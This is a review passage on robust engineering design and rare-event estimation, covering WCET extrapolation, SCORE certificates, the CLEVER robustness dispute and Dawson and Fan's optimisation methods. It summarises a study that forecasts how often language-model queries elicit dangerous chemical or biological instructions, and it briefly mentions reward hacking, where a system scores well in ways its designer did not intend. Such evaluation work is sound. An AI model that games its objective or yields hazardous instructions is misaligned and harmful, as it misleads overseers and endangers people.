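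Engineers face the same choice when they estimate the longest time a program might take to run. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025) explain in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* that extreme value theory can give tight estimates, but the analyst must decide where the tail begins and has no definitive rule for this. Methods based on probability inequalities avoid that decision but can be too cautious. For one component of a self-driving system, an existing inequality method estimated that one run in 1,000 would take more than about twice the longest time observed.

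Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation against measured outcomes in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Developers evaluate language models on thousands of queries at most, but users send billions a day. The researchers measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 queries was to elicit dangerous chemical or biological instructions, fitted a tail to the ten highest probabilities, and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted the whole distribution was too low 72% of the time. Such forecasts could warn a developer about a problem, but they are too low too often to serve as a safety guarantee.

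### Certifying stability with SCORE

Extrapolation is better justified when one can prove that a maximum exists. *SCORE*, a method published by Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa in March 2026, certifies regions of attraction, the sets of starting states from which a system returns to rest. Engineers usually do this by finding an energy-like quantity, called a Lyapunov function, and checking that it decreases everywhere in the region. Exact checks become too slow for systems with many dimensions, so SCORE estimates the function's highest rate of change and accepts the region if an upper confidence limit on this rate is below zero. It moves its samples towards high values, with some random noise, so that they concentrate where a violation is most likely.

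The rate of change is continuous on a closed and bounded region, so it has a maximum. Zanotta and colleagues prove that $\xi = -p/d$, assuming that the sampler has reached its long-run distribution and that the maximum is an isolated peak without flat ridges. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $p$ describes the form of the peak (2 for an ordinary rounded one). If the fitted $\xi$ is zero or positive, SCORE issues no certificate, whereas Dawson and Fan's algorithm would report a quantile.

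On a two-dimensional benchmark, SCORE certified 83% of the true region, against 95% for an exact method using the same Lyapunov function. It also accepted a 500-dimensional linear system within ten minutes, while none of the exact methods got beyond 20 dimensions. But Zanotta and colleagues had built that system to be stable, so the experiment shows that SCORE is fast but doesn't measure how often it would accept an unstable system. High dimensions also make the estimated ceiling sensitive to small errors in the fitted shape. With $d = 500$ and $p = 2$, the theoretical shape is −0.004, which puts the ceiling 250 scale units above the location. If the fit gave −0.008, the ceiling would be 125 units above it.

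Zanotta and colleagues call the result a "conditional statistical certificate", because a finite run can't prove the sampler has covered the region. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test too, but only as a diagnostic, and note that passing it doesn't prove the assumptions hold.

### The CLEVER dispute

Researchers had already argued over such estimates in 2018. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates how much an image must change before a classifier mislabels it. CLEVER samples the classifier's gradients near the image and uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest one.

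Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample was a classifier that first rounds its inputs. Rounding is a staircase function with zero gradient on every step, so CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust, with no warning to the user, even if a small change to the image can still fool it.

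CLEVER's creators replied that they intended the score for designers, who would know about the rounding and could bypass it when computing gradients. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, did this for a large image classifier and found that rounding no longer raised its score. Their result answers the staircase example but not the general objection, since a designer can only bypass a problem they know about. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sided with Goodfellow and said the approach had "a soundness problem". Researchers still treat CLEVER as a way to estimate sensitivity, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) includes it in a review of such methods.

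Dawson and Fan's sensitivity algorithm is less vulnerable to staircases because it compares costs at separate points, which often lie on different steps. Goodfellow's general objection still applies.

### Dependence on the simulator

All these figures also depend on the conditions Dawson and Fan chose to simulate. The 0.21 m would change if the real sensors were noisier than the simulation assumed. For the friction analysis, they fixed the box's mass at 1 kg and its target at a single position and angle, so the 0.63 doesn't cover other targets.

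Vincent and colleagues also assume an accurate simulator at first, but then calculate the effect of simulator error. Suppose the real robot's probability of exceeding any given cost is at most $\alpha$ higher than the simulated robot's. Then to bound the $\tau$ quantile of the real cost, one must bound the $\tau + \alpha$ quantile of the simulated cost. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, this method can't support any claim about events rarer than 1 in 100, no matter how many simulations one runs. A 1-in-33,000 claim would require $\alpha$ to be below 0.003 percentage points. Dawson and colleagues' driving policy failed at least four percentage points more often on the real car than in simulation, which suggests that the true gap can be far larger.

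Real trials can reduce this dependence on the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real runs with many simulated ones to estimate a robot's average performance in the real world, though not its worst case. One can also apply Vincent and colleagues' bounds directly to physical trials, without a simulator. If a robot completed 299 independent trials without failing, one could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate under those conditions was below about 1%.

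## Did robustness come at the expense of performance?

The certificate cannot make a design perform worse, because Dawson and Fan compute it, using simulations, after the optimiser has finished. A designer could still lose performance indirectly by rejecting a design that performs well but has a poor certified figure. Any direct trade-off comes from the variance penalty in the objective. In the 2022 paper, the penalty did not visibly harm performance, and on one task it helped. But Dawson and Fan tried only one non-zero weight, on two tasks, and their later work did find trade-offs.

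### Why penalise variance?

A low average can hide bad outcomes, since excellent performance under some conditions can offset poor performance under others. Dawson and Fan compare this to "reward hacking" in reinforcement learning, where a system scores well in a way its designer didn't intend. They call the variance penalty a heuristic and support it with two inequalities.

The first is Cantelli's inequality. For any threshold $c$ above the average cost,

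$$\Pr(J \ge c) \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}[J]}{\operatorname{Var}[J] + (c - \mathbb{E}[J])^2}$$

If a design's cost has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, the probability of a cost of 5 or more is at most 1/17, or 5.9%. Halving the variance reduces this limit to 3.0%, and halving the average instead reduces it to 4.7%. So an optimiser that lowers both will usually make very bad runs rarer.

Lowering the limit on the probability won't always lower the probability itself. Dawson and Fan also set $c$ to a fixed fraction of the design's worst possible cost, which changes with the design. The beacon problem has no worst possible cost because its noise is Gaussian, but the argument still works there if $c$ is a fixed cost that the designer considers unacceptable.

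The second inequality, due to Bobkov and Houdré, concerns the sensitivity constant $L$. If $L$ is finite and the exogenous parameters are independent, then

$$\operatorname{Var}[J] \le L^2\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the sum of the exogenous parameters. Unfortunately, this is the wrong way round for the purpose. A low sensitivity guarantees a low variance, but a low variance doesn't guarantee a low sensitivity.

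Suppose one exogenous parameter is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One design's cost rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the parameter increases, giving a variance of 0.083 and a sensitivity of 1. A second design has zero cost except in an interval 0.001 wide, where its cost climbs steadily to 1 and drops back to 0. Its variance is about 250 times lower, but its sensitivity is 2,000, because the cost climbs by 1 over a distance of 0.0005. The penalty favours the second design, and most batches of 512 runs would miss the spike. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that the inequality doesn't show that reducing variance reduces sensitivity, and say only that it "suggests a correlation".

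### How the penalty can make a design worse

Unusually good outcomes increase variance, just as unusually bad ones do. Suppose design A always costs 1, while design B costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. B is never worse than A and is better half the time. It has an average cost of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its score is $0.5 + 0.25\lambda$. With the paper's weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, B scores 0.525 and beats A, which scores 1. With $\lambda = 3$, B scores 1.25 and loses to A.

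At that weight, the optimiser could even improve B's score by making its good runs worse. If those runs had a cost of 0.1 instead of 0, the average cost would rise to 0.55, but the variance would fall to 0.2025 and the score to about 1.16.

A weight of 0.1 can also penalise variance heavily, depending on the scale of the cost. Multiplying every cost by 30 leaves the two designs unchanged but multiplies the averages by 30 and the variance by 900. With $\lambda = 0.1$, B would then score 37.5, worse than A's 30. A designer would therefore have to choose the weight again whenever the scale of the cost changed. Penalising only the worst outcomes, for instance through the average of the worst 5% of runs, would avoid penalising good ones.

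### What happened in the two tasks

Dawson and Fan solved both problems again without the penalty. In beacon placement, the version with the penalty had the lower average cost, which surprised them because they had expected a trade-off. In box pushing, they found no distinct benefit from the penalty. They also say that it helped less than automatic differentiation did.

The beacon result can't mean that the penalty removed a trade-off. With $\lambda = 0$ the optimiser minimises only average cost, so if it had found the best possible design, no other design could have had a lower average. It must have missed that design. It may have stopped at a poor local optimum, which the penalty helped it avoid. Dawson and Fan suggest something similar, that the penalty may smooth the objective. Alternatively, the optimiser may have fitted the design too closely to its 512 sampled conditions. Either way,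 the result suggests that the penalty can help optimisation, but it doesn't show how much performance a designer must give up for robustness.

The penalty may have been too weak to matter in box pushing. If the standard deviation of the optimised design's cost was about equal to its average of 0.0964, the penalty added only 0.0009 to the objective, or 1%. Even if the standard deviation was three times as large, the penalty was less than a tenth of the average cost.

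Two weights on two tasks are too few to draw a trade-off curve. That would require optimising each design with a range of weights and from several starting points, then plotting the average cost against the spread of costs or the cost of the worst runs.

### Designing against hard conditions

In March 2022, Dawson and Fan were already trying another way to make designs robust. They searched for conditions that made a design fail and optimised against those, instead of penalising variance over random conditions. *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic* (Dawson and Fan, 2022) applied this to a satellite that must approach another one. The user writes the requirements in a formal language for events over time, such as that the satellite must eventually come within 10 cm of its target, but must not come within 2 m until it has slowed to 0.1 m/s.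 The software then computes the margin by which a plan meets the requirements, and a negative margin means the plan fails.

The planner works as follows:

1. It draws eight random starting positions and velocities for the satellite.
2. It finds the plan with the best average score over these conditions.
3. It follows gradients in the other direction to find a condition that makes this plan perform as badly as possible.
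4. It adds this counterexample to the set and optimises again, and it stops when the same counterexample comes back or after ten rounds.

Dawson and Fan ran 50 trials on each of two missions and tested every plan against adversarial conditions. Their planner failed 3 times on the first mission and 4 times on the second, which also required the satellite to wait near the target. The next-best method, which averaged over 64 random conditions, failed 14 and 17 times and took more than twice as long. Dawson and Fan's planner usually needed only two counterexamples added to the original eight.

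This reduced the computation needed for robustness, but it doesn't show whether robustness reduced performance. The objective included a small penalty on thrust, and a robust plan might well burn more fuel. Dawson and Fan compared the methods on safety margin and planning time, but not on fuel use.

Following gradients to a single worst condition has a weakness, which is that the search can stop at one local failure and miss the others. In their next method, Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, sampled many failures instead. The method picks conditions with probability proportional to

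$$p_0(\phi)\,e^{J(\theta,\phi)}$$

where $p_0(\phi)$ is how likely the condition is to begin with. A condition half as likely as another but with a cost higher by 1 therefore comes up about 1.4 times as often. The software alternates between sampling designs that do well on the current failures and sampling new failures for the best design, so the failures don't go out of date as the design improves.

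Dawson and Fan tested the resulting designs on 100,000 random conditions. One baseline, domain randomisation, minimises average cost over randomly sampled conditions. In a drone-formation task and a power-grid task, it appeared to have fixed every known failure, but the larger test revealed a long tail of bad outcomes. Only their method accurately predicted how badly its designs could perform.

The effect on performance varied by task. In the formation task, the new designs performed substantially better than those from either baseline. But domain randomisation sometimes achieved a lower average cost, probably because it optimised for easier conditions. Dawson and Fan suggested mixing predicted failures with ordinary random conditions to get some of the benefits of both.

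The trade-off was clearest in the power grid problem. An operator must set the output of each generator without knowing which transmission lines will fail, and the cost combines generation expenses with penalties for overloads and unsafe voltages. The new designs had cost distributions with much lighter tails but a higher best-case cost. This makes sense, since keeping spare capacity for a line failure adds expense even when no line fails.

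### Safer driving, and less overtaking

*RADIUM* (2024) extended the sampling method to robots that steer by camera. It also changed the aim from minimising cost everywhere to keeping cost below a failure threshold while staying close to the original policy, which should limit how much a repair reduces performance. On the tasks without cameras, Dawson and colleagues found that the gradient-based version had lower failure rates and costs than both gradient-based baselines. Its average cost was also lower, so there was no sign of a trade-off in average performance.

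On the one-tenth-scale car, the driving policy failed in 5 of 20 hardware trials before the repair and 1 of 20 after it, under conditions drawn at random rather than chosen to be difficult. If the two policies were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 18% of the time. The drop in simulation is much stronger evidence, because it comes from 1,000 trials of each policy.

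The repaired policy may have gained safety at the expense of performance. The task was to overtake two other vehicles, but in the simulated example that Dawson and colleagues describe, the repaired policy was less aggressive and avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. A passenger in a hurry might consider that worse performance, even if the cost function doesn't penalise it.

None of these results shows how the 2022 method would have done, because the domain-randomisation baselines had no variance penalty. In the 2023 experiments, Dawson and Fan also gave every method the same population sizes, with only 5 or 10 sets of conditions at a time, whereas the 2022 method averaged over 512. A baseline with the penalty and 512 sets of conditions might have found more of the rare conditions in which a design performs badly.

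In his thesis, Dawson presents the three approaches as a sequence. He describes the adversarial planner as a way to reduce the number of samples needed, and the Bayesian method as a way to find more diverse failures. He doesn't say in the abstract that the variance penalty failed, and nobody appears to have tested it against the later methods.

### Measuring the price of robustness

Other researchers have measured the trade-off more directly. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) uses Bertsimas and Sim's term "price of robustness" for the performance a design loses in the expected scenario because the designer also prepared for other scenarios. The higher best-case cost on the power grid is close to this, but the 2022 paper has no equivalent measurement.

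The price can be high. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025) compares four designs for the same problem and finds that ranking them by performance gives the opposite order to ranking them by robustness. Three of them are below, with lower objective values being better:

| Design | Objective value | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| First | 22.26 | 8.8% |
| Second | 34.01 | 5.4% |
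| Third | 77.68 | 1.6% |

Across the full set, cutting the failure probability tenfold multiplied the objective value by 4.13. This result comes from only one problem, but a designer would need this kind of information to choose a weight sensibly.

*Robust Co-design Optimisation for Agile Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2026) describes a case where the trade-off affected the shape of the aircraft. When the optimiser considered only ideal conditions, it moved the wing forward and produced an unstable drone, on which small disturbances tend to grow. This made the drone agile but dependent on aggressive control, and its performance degraded significantly in wind or when its parameters were slightly wrong. The robust design succeeded in every test across five scenarios, which included wind and errors of up to 10% in the design parameters.

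One can also make robustness the objective. Girlanda, Shala and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Co-Design of Canonical Underactuated Systems for Increased Certifiable Stability*, maximised the region of states from which a controller can bring a system back to its planned motion. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, they increased the region's estimated volume by a factor of 2.17 without changing the hardware. Their optimiser did this partly by adjusting how heavily the controller penalises effort and error, so the definition of good performance could change to whatever gave the most stability. This is reasonable for balancing a pole but would be risky for a robot with a tight energy budget.

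### Leaving the choice to the designer

Gioele Zardini's group at MIT avoids combining performance and robustness into one score. *On Composable and Parametric Uncertainty in Systems Co-Design* (Huang, Furter and Zardini, 2025) describes each component by what it provides and what it requires. A battery, for example, provides energy and requires money and weight. The framework connects the components and calculates how uncertainty in each affects the whole system, so the designer sees a distribution of outcomes for each option.

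They applied it to a delivery drone, with 1,000 random samples for each combination of battery type and payload. At low payloads, nickel-metal hydride batteries had the lowest expected lifetime cost, but their cost varied more and was sometimes very high. A designer using Dawson and Fan's objective would have to settle this trade-off in advance by picking $\lambda$. Although all the uncertain battery and motor parameters were Gaussian, the distribution of costs had several peaks, so a mean and a variance would have described it poorly.

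Some outcomes, such as a design being infeasible, can't be averaged. MIT's *Accounting for uncertainty to help engineers design complex systems* reports a 12.8% chance that a battery design would be infeasible with a payload of 1,750 grams. "Our system provides the tradeoffs, and then the user can reason about the design," Zardini said. But comparing whole distributions is harder than comparing scores, and Huang and colleagues leave efficient optimisation to future work.

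Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design*, extend the framework to compute the probability that a design meets its requirements, since best-case and worst-case limits alone can't distinguish a design that is almost always safe from one that is cautious everywhere. They also let a designer make decisions in stages, such as choosing a sensor, measuring how well it works, and only then choosing the algorithm to go with it. This could reduce the performance given up for robustness, because the designer no longer has to prepare the algorithm for every way the sensor might have turned out. Dawson and Fan's optimiser fixes every design parameter before any of the conditions are observed.
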